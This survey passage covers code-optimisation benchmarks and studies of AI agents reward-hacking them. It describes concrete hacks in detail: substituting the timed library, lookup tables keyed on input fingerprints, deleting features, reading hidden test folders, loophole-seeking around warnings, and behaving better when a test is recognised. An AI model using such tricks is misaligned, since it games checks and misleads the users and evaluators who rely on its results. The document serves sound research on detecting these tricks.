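SOL-ExecBench might also have trouble with a fingerprint like Twinkle's. Its harness copies the inputs to a new address before every timed run, which defeats code that recognises inputs by their address. Code that recognises them by their values can still work if those values stay the same, and Lin and colleagues rely on their LLM judge to notice such code. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, gives credit only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip. That check would expose a plain lookup,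 but perhaps not a kernel that copied a stored answer.

Twinkle's own, simpler proposal is to give the code a new, secret input for every timed run and never reuse that input. This makes any stored answer useless, but the harness must generate many more inputs and check the answer to each one.

Some users submit the same problem repeatedly, and for them a cache is a real improvement. For such cases, Twinkle recommends publishing separate times for new and repeated inputs, much as Luo and colleagues require. Twinkle's honest solver would then be listed at 29.9 ms for new inputs, and the cached version at 1.2 ms for repeated ones. Users who rarely see the same matrix twice would know to ignore the second figure.

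## GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency: optimising real software repositories

To speed up a program much larger than a GPU kernel, someone usually has to find out first which of its many functions is making it slow. Three benchmark suites test whether AI agents can speed up real code repositories such as NumPy and the data-analysis library pandas. The tasks are based on changes found on GitHub that human developers had made to improve performance. In each task, an agent gets the repository as it was just before such a change and has to make some part of it faster. The agent submits a patch, which is a set of edits, and the resulting speed is compared with the speed achieved by the developer's own patch, known as the reference patch.

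| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Repositories | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| What the harness times | Performance tests, some of them hidden from the agent | The repository's own unit tests | A script that the agent has seen |
| Score | Share of tasks with at least 95% of the human speedup | Average reduction in running time | Harmonic mean of agent speedup divided by human speedup |

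GSO gives no partial credit. If the developer made an operation 10 times as fast, a correct patch with a 9.5x speedup passes and one with a 9.4x speedup fails.

*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures speed with unit tests, short programs that developers write to check individual functions. The harness runs each test 20 times before and after the patch and discards outliers. It then shortens the old times by 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on, checking at each step whether the new times are still significantly lower. The largest reduction that passes is the patch's score on that test. He and colleagues tell agents which functions to speed up but don't point them to the tests, because an agent that knew the tests could delete every feature they don't use. The developers' patches scored 10.85 per cent on average, and the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 2.26 per cent.

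Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, wrote a slow script for each task and give partial credit. If the developer's patch runs the script 5 times as fast and the agent's runs it 1.2 times as fast, the agent's ratio r is 1.2 / 5 = 0.24. A patch that breaks a test counts as no change, or a speedup of 1x. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratios:

H = n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

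Any ratio below 0.001 counts as 0.001. The best of the 15 models that Ma and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.225.

### GSO's hack detector

GSO's prompt, which appears on Epoch AI's page *GSO*, includes an instruction not to "overoptimize for just the specific inputs" in the test script. Many patches did so anyway, and in November 2025 the GSO team introduced a detector to find them. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes the detector as an LLM judge built on GPT-5. The judge receives the relevant tests, the developer's patch, the agent's patch and short criteria for telling improvements from hacks. The system collects several independent verdicts from GPT-5 and uses the majority verdict. If five out of seven verdicts call a patch a hack, the system labels it a hack with 71 per cent confidence (5/7).

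The team adjusted the detector and its criteria by checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged. This can reveal false alarms but not missed hacks, and the team doesn't report how often either occurs. Taking a majority vote helps when GPT-5 is inconsistent, but not when it makes the same mistake every time.

The correctness tests alone cut the hack rate from 30 per cent of attempts to 18 per cent. For o3, hacks that passed these tests reached 30 per cent of attempts. The 95 per cent speedup threshold removed most of the remaining hacks, leaving a rate of 1 to 5 per cent. Many tricks speed up only some inputs, so they fall short of the developer's patch when the harness times a wider range of workloads.

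The remaining hacks still mattered because models solved so few tasks. GPT-5, for example, had an official score of 6.9 per cent, or seven tasks. If two of those were hacks, they would make up more than a quarter of its score. When the team penalised hacks, o3 fell from second to sixth place and Kimi K2 from fifth to tenth.

Scores on GSO have risen a long way since 2025, when the first agents tested solved fewer than 5 per cent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25 per cent, according to the winter update from GSO (2025), and Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 40.2 per cent. GSO's official leaderboard now has a column for hack-adjusted scores. The 1 to 5 per cent figure describes older models, so it may not hold for current ones.

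### Patches that passed the tests

One flagged patch came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trying to speed up Datasets, a library for handling machine-learning data. When a user asks for consecutive rows of a table, the library can return them as a single slice, about 100 times as fast as collecting them one by one. But it must first confirm that the row numbers are consecutive. The developer's patch checks every number once, when the dataset is created, while Claude's checks only the first, middle and last.

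That check wrongly treats the row numbers 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 as consecutive, because the first, middle and last are 0, 2 and 4, as in a consecutive run. The library then returns row 3 where the user asked for row 7. GSO's tests used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers. For random numbers from a table of N rows, the chance of passing both comparisons is roughly 1/N², or one in 100 million for 10,000 rows, so random tests would almost never expose the fault.

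A Gemini model sped up Pydantic, a library that checks whether data has the right types, by removing a feature. Whenever a program created a certain kind of data model, Pydantic recorded it under the name of the code that had requested it. Finding that name was slow because Pydantic examined the whole chain of functions then running. The developer fixed this by looking up only the function that mattered, whereas Gemini deleted the recording step. Creating these data models became almost instant, but pickling, Python's standard method of saving objects, could no longer find them and stopped working for them. The tests passed because none of them tried to save one.

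These two patches could be careless engineering as easily as deliberate cheating. o3's patch to NumPy is harder to explain as carelessness. It added a file that Python runs automatically at start-up, and that file removed the repository's NumPy from the list of places Python searches for code. The harness then timed a different copy of NumPy, already installed on the machine, with o3's own functions inserted.

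SWE-fficiency is more exposed to overfitting because it times only the script the agent was given. *PerfAgent* (2026), which tests an optimisation agent on both SWE-fficiency and GSO, gives this as the reason success rates are much higher on SWE-fficiency. Ma and colleagues saw patches that hard-coded the shapes or types of the script's data. One patch skipped a pandas operation and returned the input table unchanged.

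Some agents also wrote code that checked whether the benchmark was calling it, or that saved results from one timed run to reuse in the next. The harness now rejects patches that add such checks. To prevent reuse, it starts each timed run in a fresh copy of the program.

An agent can still reuse results within a run, and sometimes that is legitimate. In the plotting library Matplotlib, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patch stored the last rotation calculated and reused it if the next angle was the same. The patch was 2.4 times as fast as the original, against 1.9 times for the developer's, so it counted as better than the human solution. But it helps only programs that repeat an angle, as the benchmark script did, while the developer's patch made every rotation faster.

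### Replaying the developers' patches

The reference patches in a benchmark of this kind also need to be reliably faster than the original code. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying all 740 patches 12 times, three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. The machines had Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025.

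The problems they found are measurement errors, not cheating. Human developers wrote these patches for their own projects, and no AI agent took part.

| Suite | Tasks | Faster than the original in all 12 replays | Met the suite's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time | Typical variation between replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% | 3.8 points |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% | 1.4 points |
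| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% | 2.4 points |

The suite's own rule is the one its creators used to select tasks. GSO requires a speedup of at least 1.2x on every selected test, or 1.1x for some tasks with few tests. Most of the GSO patches that failed this rule were still faster than the original code in every replay, but fell below the minimum on at least one test. SWE-fficiency requires the improvement to exceed twice the standard deviation of the new running times. Only six tasks couldn't run properly, for reasons such as missing files or a processor instruction that some machines lack.

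Requiring success in all 12 replays is strict. A task with an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting the rule in each replay would meet it in all 12 only 54 per cent of the time (0.95^12). Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have excluded usable tasks, so although only 39 GSO tasks passed, the other 63 aren't necessarily worthless.

SWE-Perf's problem is more serious. Its timings varied less than those of the other suites, but the typical patch had almost no measurable effect, so even small variations could cancel the gain. The −0.03 per cent figure exaggerates the contrast because it uses SWE-Perf's cautious scoring method, while the other two figures are plain changes in running time. Even so, only about a third of SWE-Perf's patches beat the original code every time.

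Chen and colleagues suspect that the choice of workload is the cause. SWE-Perf times unit tests, which developers write to check correctness and which took an average of 0.28 seconds before the patch. The other suites use workloads designed so that the slow code noticeably affects the running time. He and colleagues also picked SWE-Perf's 140 tasks from more than 100,000 proposed changes partly by their timings, so some may have been included because of lucky measurements.

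Ma and colleagues had reported that SWE-fficiency scores varied by less than 0.5 per cent between runs. This doesn't contradict the audit, because they measured the overall score repeatedly on one type of machine, whereas Chen and colleagues changed the processor and looked at each task. An overall score can be stable even when results on individual tasks vary, especially if a few very bad results dominate it.

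### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

A few bad results do dominate SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean. Suppose an agent matches the developer on 497 tasks, with a ratio of 1 on each, and scores the minimum of 0.001 on the last. Its overall score is

498 / (497 + 1,000) ≈ 0.33

Under GSO's rule, the same results would score 99.8 per cent.

Chen and colleagues found that the worst ten tasks made up 58.5 to 82.8 per cent of the formula's denominator, depending on the model. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task made up a third. Without it, the model's score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34.

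The penalty for breaking a test also depends on the developer's speedup. A patch that breaks a test counts as a speedup of 1x, so its ratio to the developer's speedup is 0.83 if the developer achieved 1.2x, but only 0.001 if the developer achieved 1,000x. One failure can therefore lower a model's score far more than dozens of others.

To see how much this matters, Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5 and recalculated the scores of eight models that appear on both GSO and SWE-fficiency.

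| Model | GSO score | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency score | SWE-fficiency rank | Rank with the minimum at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 1 | 0.155 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 2 | 0.148 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 3 | 0.225 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 4 | 0.102 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 5 | 0.116 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 6 | 0.106 | 6 | 6 |
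| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 7 | 0.157 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 8 | 0.031 | 8 | 8 |

Of the 28 pairs that the eight models form, nine are ordered differently in the official rankings, but only three are with the higher minimum. The agents' patches are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule. The higher minimum isn't necessarily right, though, because someone who plans to accept an agent's patches without much checking may want a score that heavily penalises rare disasters.

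GSO's simpler rule has a weakness too, because a patch that just misses the threshold scores the same as one that does nothing. Each of the 102 tasks is worth about one percentage point, and GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by one task.

Chen and colleagues also took the best patch from ten public submissions for each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had met their suite's rule in every replay. These patches matched or beat the developers' on 384 tasks and beat the original code on 449. Picking the best of ten favours lucky timings, and some winners may be hacks that the tests missed. Still, the result suggests that developers' patches will soon be too easy a target. The 32 tasks in *Accelerate Bench* (2026) instead come from scientific applications and supercomputing competitions, and agents must speed up the whole application.

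### Shortcuts in PERFOPT-Bench

For *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 12 tasks by inserting performance problems into C programs adapted from open-source code. They ran seven combinations of a model and an agent program once on each task, inspected the speedups that looked too large, and found seven shortcuts among the 84 results. The true number may be higher, because they examined only suspicious results and a single expert reviewed them.

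In one typical case, an agent studied how the validation program called the code and then rewrote the code to suit those calls. For example, if a test always stores dictionary values that follow a simple pattern, an agent could write code that calculates each value from its key without storing anything. Cui and colleagues later proposed a rule for task descriptions that would forbid this, requiring a dictionary lookup to return a value that the program actually stored.

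The largest false speedup was 492.8x. Another, of 110x on a climate model, came from substituting a file produced by the build process, and the researchers discarded that result. They reran the other six cases under stricter instructions and got speedups between 1.0x and 13.1x. This shows that some agents could find large legitimate gains on tasks where they had first taken a shortcut. Because the reruns were new attempts, they don't show how much of the original speedups was real.

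Cui and colleagues found shortcuts most often with GPT-5.5, though Kimi K2.6 also produced one. They accept some specialisation, as long as the same idea would still give a similar speedup on data equivalent to the test data.

### Edits that miss the bottleneck

An agent can also write an honest, correct patch that changes the wrong part of the program. If a function takes 5 per cent of the running time, even making it infinitely fast would speed up the program by only about 1.05x (1 / 0.95). Ma and colleagues found that more than 68 per cent of the developers' gains in SWE-fficiency came from functions that the agents never edited. The agents also tended to stop early, after finding any measurable improvement.

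Microservices, which split an application into many small programs that communicate over a network, make the search harder. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) reports that many patches to such systems worked correctly but made no measurable difference to the system's overall performance. The best agent scored 42 out of 100.

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a description of the bottleneck. Its 54 tasks come from vLLM and SGLang, two programs that run large language models for many users at once. A patch succeeds if it is faster than the developer's or at most 5 per cent slower. An LLM judge then compares the two patches to check whether the agent changed the same or related code.

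Four agents made 216 attempts in total, and 100 of the patches were fast enough. In 15 of those, the judge decided that the agent had missed the stated bottleneck, and Nangia and colleagues call these "lucky wins". In another 98 attempts, the agent found the right code but failed to match the developer's speed. After finding the right code, the agents' main difficulty was therefore writing a good enough improvement.

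A lucky win may still be a good patch, because users benefit from a speedup wherever it comes from. Nobody has checked the judge's decisions against those of human reviewers, either. But some lucky wins may not be speedups, because each patch is compared with the developer's patch, not the original code. If the developer gained only 4 per cent, a patch that did nothing would still be close enough to succeed.

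In one lucky win, however, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the developer's speed for a language model called Bamba-9B by fixing the dimensions of some arrays in the code. The model then produced garbage, and its accuracy on a standard test fell from 32 per cent to zero. A separate accuracy test revealed the failure, which the speed measurement had not detected.

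## Experiments that compare visible scores with held-out results

Several research groups have turned checks like the Bamba-9B accuracy test into experiments. They let an agent improve a score it can see, measure the finished code in a second way hidden from the agent, and count how often the two measurements disagree.

### Weco AI's study of code optimisation

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao and colleagues applied this method to 43 KernelBench tasks and 10 contest problems from ALE-Bench. The researchers work for Weco AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells agents that optimise code, though a finding that such agents often fail is unlikely to help it sell them.

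In each run, an agent using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex or Claude Opus 4.5 spent 100 steps editing code to raise a public score. For a kernel, the public score was its speedup when timed alone, and the private score was the training speed of a whole AI model that used it. For a contest problem, the public score came from a limited set of test cases and the private score from the full hidden set.

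A run counted as a hack if it improved the public score but not the private one. For a kernel, that meant a public speedup above 1x and either a private speedup of 1x or less or a failure in the private test. By this definition, as mentioned earlier, 73.8 per cent of runs on KernelBench and 46.8 per cent on ALE-Bench were hacks.

Some of the behaviour this covers is plainly illegitimate. For example, an agent can make a kernel faster by turning off the calculation of gradients, which a model needs in order to learn. But a sound kernel can also count as a hack. Suppose that a kernel takes up 1 per cent of the training time and the agent makes it twice as fast. The speedup of the whole training run is

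1 / (0.99 + 0.01/2) ≈ 1.005

A gain of half a per cent can easily disappear in measurement noise.

Noise can create apparent hacks even when the agent has achieved nothing. If the code is unchanged, the best of 100 noisy public timings will almost certainly be above 1x, but a single private timing has about an even chance of being at or below 1x. About half of such runs would then count as hacks.

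The private tasks are also harder, because Zhao and colleagues chose more complex uses of the same code rather than further examples of the public task. The 73.8 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a gain on an isolated kernel failed to speed up training, but a poor estimate of how often agents cheated. On ALE-Bench, both scores come from test cases for the same problem, which may be one reason for the lower rate there.

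Longer searches widened the gap, which rose on KernelBench from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. The study's abstract calls these figures hacking rates, but the body describes them as the difference between the share of tasks with a public gain and the share with a private gain. The body's description is probably correct, since a hacking rate after 100 steps should be close to the overall 73.8 per cent.

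This rise could occur even if agents didn't turn to cheating late in the search, because a run can count as a hack only once its public speedup exceeds 1x. A run that has found nothing by step 10 may first pass that threshold at step 50 and be counted as a hack then. Zhao and colleagues suggest that most of the legitimate gains come in the early steps, and that the search then increasingly selects changes that help only the public score.

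### SpecBench and the discarded compiler

The same team's later benchmark, SpecBench, measures whether software is correct, not how fast it runs. Its results still matter for performance work because an agent loop relies on tests to reject code that is fast but broken.

SpecBench has 30 tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. An average of 93 more tests per task are held out, and these combine the features. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check separately whether a program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query.

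Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap between the two pass rates. The gap is zero both for a perfect program and for one that fails every test, so a small gap is little evidence of quality unless the pass rates are high.

Agents of every kind passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and held-out results grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Zhao and colleagues attribute this growth to the number of possible interactions between features, which increases much faster than the number of features.

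However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and the long tasks differ from the short ones in other ways. For example, nearly all of the longest require the agent to write C, while most of the shortest use Python, a more forgiving language.

The effect of longer search was also less clear than on KernelBench. The typical gap between visible and held-out scores never disappeared, and it grew late in the search with the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. The gap stayed fairly flat with the Autoresearch strategy, which always keeps the version with the best visible score. But no strategy was best for every agent. Codex did best on the held-out tests with AIDE's tree search and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas another agent, OpenCode, had its largest gap with AIDE.

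In one run, Codex, working under AIDE, had to write a compiler for C. It produced a genuine one of 7,900 lines, which the search then discarded in favour of a lookup table. To build the 2,900-line table, Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler, and saved their outputs. The new "compiler" computed a fingerprint of the source code it received, looked up the fingerprint in the table and produced a program that printed the saved output.

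| Version | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Lookup table | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

AIDE selects by visible score, so it chose the table. A user would have received a program that couldn't compile anything new, although the search had already found one that could.

Deliberate exploits of this kind were rare on SpecBench. *EvilGenie*, which uses difficult programming-contest problems, gives some idea of what else held-out tests catch. Three coding agents produced 14 solutions that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers judged seven to be hacks and three to be rough heuristics that didn't solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests missed three more heuristics, all written by Claude Sonnet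 4, which passed every test because the test cases didn't cover enough of the possible inputs.

### Self-critique and more visible tests

Zhao and colleagues tried to reduce hacking on KernelBench and ALE-Bench by having the model criticise its own work. At certain points, they showed it the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, later prompts included the warning. The scoring stayed the same.

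| When the model reviewed its work | Hacks on KernelBench | Hacks on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Each KernelBench figure comes from 387 runs (43 tasks, three models and three repeats), so a drop of 17 points is unlikely to be pure chance. Yet it's hard to think of a reason why reviewing 15 per cent of steps should work when reviewing 10 or 20 per cent doesn't. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, since a sudden gain may come from a trick, but on ALE-Bench that version had the most hacks. With only ten ALE-Bench problems, one or two could have a large effect on the rate.

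A lower hacking rate isn't necessarily an improvement either. If self-critique made an agent so cautious that it found fewer public gains, the rate would fall even if no more kernels sped up training.

Another remedy is to show the agent better tests. On SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, some about as hard as the held-out tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. They conclude that better tests help when the agent could have written the right code but the original tests didn't require it, and don't help much when the task is too hard for the agent.

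The database result looks less impressive because the task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points. Harder visible tests can also shrink the gap by lowering the visible score without improving the software. The held-out score alone would be a better measure of whether the remedy worked.

Agents may also learn tricks from earlier attempts, even rejected ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected, and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Vaid studied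 teams, but many optimisation loops also show an agent a record of past attempts. If the same effect occurs there, deleting a detected hack from the record would be safer than leaving it in with a low score.

### Instructions not to cheat

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested how well this works on 89 tasks that involve coding and other work at a command line. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder called "admin", where the agent could find them, and installed software that recorded every access to those files. This method doesn't need an LLM judge, but it detects only this kind of cheating, so the true rates of cheating may be higher.

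Each of five models attempted every task once without a warning and once with each of four warnings. The vaguest warning said the environment might contain a vulnerability and told the agent to avoid it. The next mentioned a possible information leak. The third told the agent not to open files with solutions or tests, and the most specific named the folder.

| Model | No warning | Vulnerability | Leak | Solutions or tests | Named folder |
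|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The results without a warning are hard to call cheating, because the folder's README file described the contents but didn't forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the task without them.

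Roth and colleagues regard the vaguest warning as the most realistic, because a designer who knew about a specific flaw could fix it. That warning roughly halved the rate at which four of the models opened the files, but they still did so in 12 to 25 per cent of runs. Gemini's rate rose by 12 points. The increase could be chance, given fewer than 90 runs per condition, but in one run Gemini considered the warning and decided that copying the reference solution was legitimate problem-solving. Specific warnings worked much better, although GLM-5.2 found a loophole in the most specific one, which prohibited reading the folder's contents. GLM-5.2 reasoned that running the scripts inside might still be allowed.

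Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found a similar pattern in 1,518 runs of cybersecurity tasks by 22 models. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0 per cent under a neutral prompt to 8.5 per cent under the strictest anti-cheating prompt, but such prompts increased cheating in four models.

The warnings that worked best in both studies named specific actions. Overfitting would be harder to prohibit this way, because an agent can easily tell whether it has opened a forbidden folder, but not whether an optimisation is too specific to the benchmark.

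### Do better models hack less?

On SpecBench, stronger models seem to have smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, though even the strongest had some gap. Zhao and colleagues judged strength by each model's score on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, and compared it with the model's average gap.

However, this trend follows almost automatically from how the gap is defined. Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap is roughly 100 per cent minus the held-out score. The smaller gap for stronger models therefore mostly means that they write better software, and doesn't show that they are less likely to cheat.

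*EvilGenie* looks more directly at cheating, such as writing the expected answers into the code or editing the test files. It found no significant trend in cheating over time across models from several developers, although cheating declined among Anthropic's reasoning models as they became more capable. But the problems stayed the same, so the newer models had less need to cheat and may still cheat on harder ones.

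Other results from *EvilGenie* support that explanation. Nine of its 154 problems had faulty or overly strict tests, which sometimes made an honest pass almost impossible. Codex, running on GPT-5, wrote expected answers into its code on four of these nine problems, but on only one of the other 145. Roth and colleagues also found that agents opened the forbidden files more often on harder tasks. If agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, a stronger model will cheat less on a fixed benchmark but may cheat as much as earlier models did once people give it harder work.

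Greater ability can also help a model find shortcuts. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, tested models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, with the usual harness and with a stricter one that blocked ways of finding leaked answers. The stricter harness lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than one point and that of the newer Opus 4.8 Max by 14.1 points. Training methods may matter as much as ability. According to Zhao and colleagues, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that reinforcement learning after initial training raised a model's exploit rate from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent.

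How models rank also depends heavily on the task. In Weco's first study, without self-critique, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate of the three models on KernelBench (84.0 per cent) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3 per cent), while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on KernelBench (70.5 per cent) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7 per cent). Roth and colleagues ran four of the models from their study on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. The models hacked at most 2 per cent of the tasks on EvilGenie and 78 to 100 per cent on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by hacking because the tests contradict the instructions. GLM-5.2, which opened the forbidden files more often than the other three, hacked the least on ImpossibleBench.

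The code around a model can change the rate too. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², another Weco system, in which one agent repeatedly rewrites the code that controls how a second agent searches and what its prompts contain. The system kept a rewrite only if the new version scored better on private data, and it accepted seven of 99 rewrites in eight days. The underlying model, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed the same.

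The researchers then had several versions of the agent optimise kernels for isolated speed and tested the kernels by training whole models with them, much as in the earlier study. Across 38 combinations of kernel and model, the hacking rate was 55 per cent for the original agent, 39 per cent for an intermediate version and 32 per cent for the final version. Weco's commercial agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, had the same rate as the intermediate version.

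Across the 38 combinations, the number of hacks fell from 21 to 12, or from 55 to 32 per cent, and the final version beat the commercial agent by only three. Some combinations also share a kernel, so they aren't independent. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Srikanth and colleagues couldn't identify which rewrites caused it. One possible cause is a statement, added to every prompt that asks for code, that a hidden test will decide the score. Luu had told his regex agent much the same thing.

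The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 per cent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that those two companies made the seven models with the lowest rates. At the other end, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs.

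These differences are too large to dismiss, and they suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But Gray Swan counts a wide range of misbehaviour. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. A model that avoids such actions may still overfit to a benchmark.

A low cheating rate may also mean that a model recognises the test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports Gray Swan's figure of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured a rate of 34 per cent in a different test, which offered the model an obvious chance to cheat. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent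 behaviour. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1.

peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It did include a performance task, however, in which Fable 5.2 had to speed up a function from NetworkX, a library for analysing networks. The task had known flaws, and peralice had raised the target speed so that an honest solution couldn't easily reach it. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of the work outside the timed function and tailored many of its optimisations to the inputs used for scoring.

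## TPC and MLPerf: industry benchmarks with audits

The researchers who ran these experiments decided for themselves how closely to inspect an agent's code, but two industry bodies make inspection a condition of publishing a result. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), whose benchmarks measure databases, requires an independent auditor or a review board to approve every result. MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks for AI hardware, has competitors read one another's code and audits a few submissions.

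### Oracle's discrete transactions

In the mid-1980s, database vendors advertised their results on two tests that no organisation supervised, and they often left out requirements that would have lowered their scores. Eight companies founded the TPC in August 1988 to stop this (Shanley, 1998, *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*). The TPC's first benchmark, TPC-A, simulated simple bank transactions and measured how many a system could complete per second.

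In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database purely to raise its TPC-A results. An ordinary transaction changes the data as it runs, and the database saves the old values so that it can restore them if something goes wrong. A discrete transaction held back its changes until the end, so the database didn't have to save the old values. This made it faster, but it couldn't read its own changes as it ran, which made the option unsuitable for many programs. TPC-A's transactions were short and simple enough to avoid the problem.

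The Standish Group argued that a typical customer would never use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, and Shanley, writing for the TPC, concedes that Oracle had a point. The rules required companies to test commercially available software, but they didn't prohibit a feature that a vendor had added to its product just for the test.

The TPC never decided whether Oracle's option was a benchmark special. Instead, in September 1993 it banned products, technologies and pricing whose "primary purpose" was to improve TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". The ban took effect in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and withdrew all its results by October.

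The TPC's wording requires more judgement than SPEC's current rule, which sets a numerical threshold for speeding up other software. "Primary purpose" would also be hard to apply to FRE, since Luu had told his agent not to overfit. But the clause also bans anything that improves benchmark results without improving real-world performance, and FRE's changed interface would fail that test regardless of intent.

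The ban covers pricing because TPC results include a system's cost as well as its speed. IT Jungle (2004) traced some of the worst gaming of TPC-C, a later benchmark, to prices. Vendors could simulate users with a program but had to include the price of the terminals real users would need, so they soon created special low-cost terminals.

### Auditors, reports and challenges

Until 1993 the TPC's members checked a result only after a company had published it, when a false claim might already have hurt competitors. The TPC therefore began certifying auditors to approve results before publication. Under the current policies of the TPC (2024), a prospective auditor normally has to score at least 85 per cent on an exam about the benchmark, work as an apprentice to an existing auditor, and win a vote of the members.

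The company running the test picks an auditor from the TPC's list, negotiates the fee and pays it directly. The auditor checks the hardware, the software, the prices and the output of each run, and may demand a fuller audit if the performance is far above earlier results. If a rule is ambiguous, the auditor should choose the stricter reading.

The company then files a full disclosure report, with source code and settings, detailed enough for another member to recreate the result. Competitors have 60 days to challenge it, or longer for anything they couldn't examine because it wasn't yet on sale. A technical board investigates each challenge, and the members vote on its recommendation. Members may also copy the tuning methods in the report for their own TPC tests. This lowers the cost of competing, but it also spreads any trick that the auditor and the challengers have accepted.

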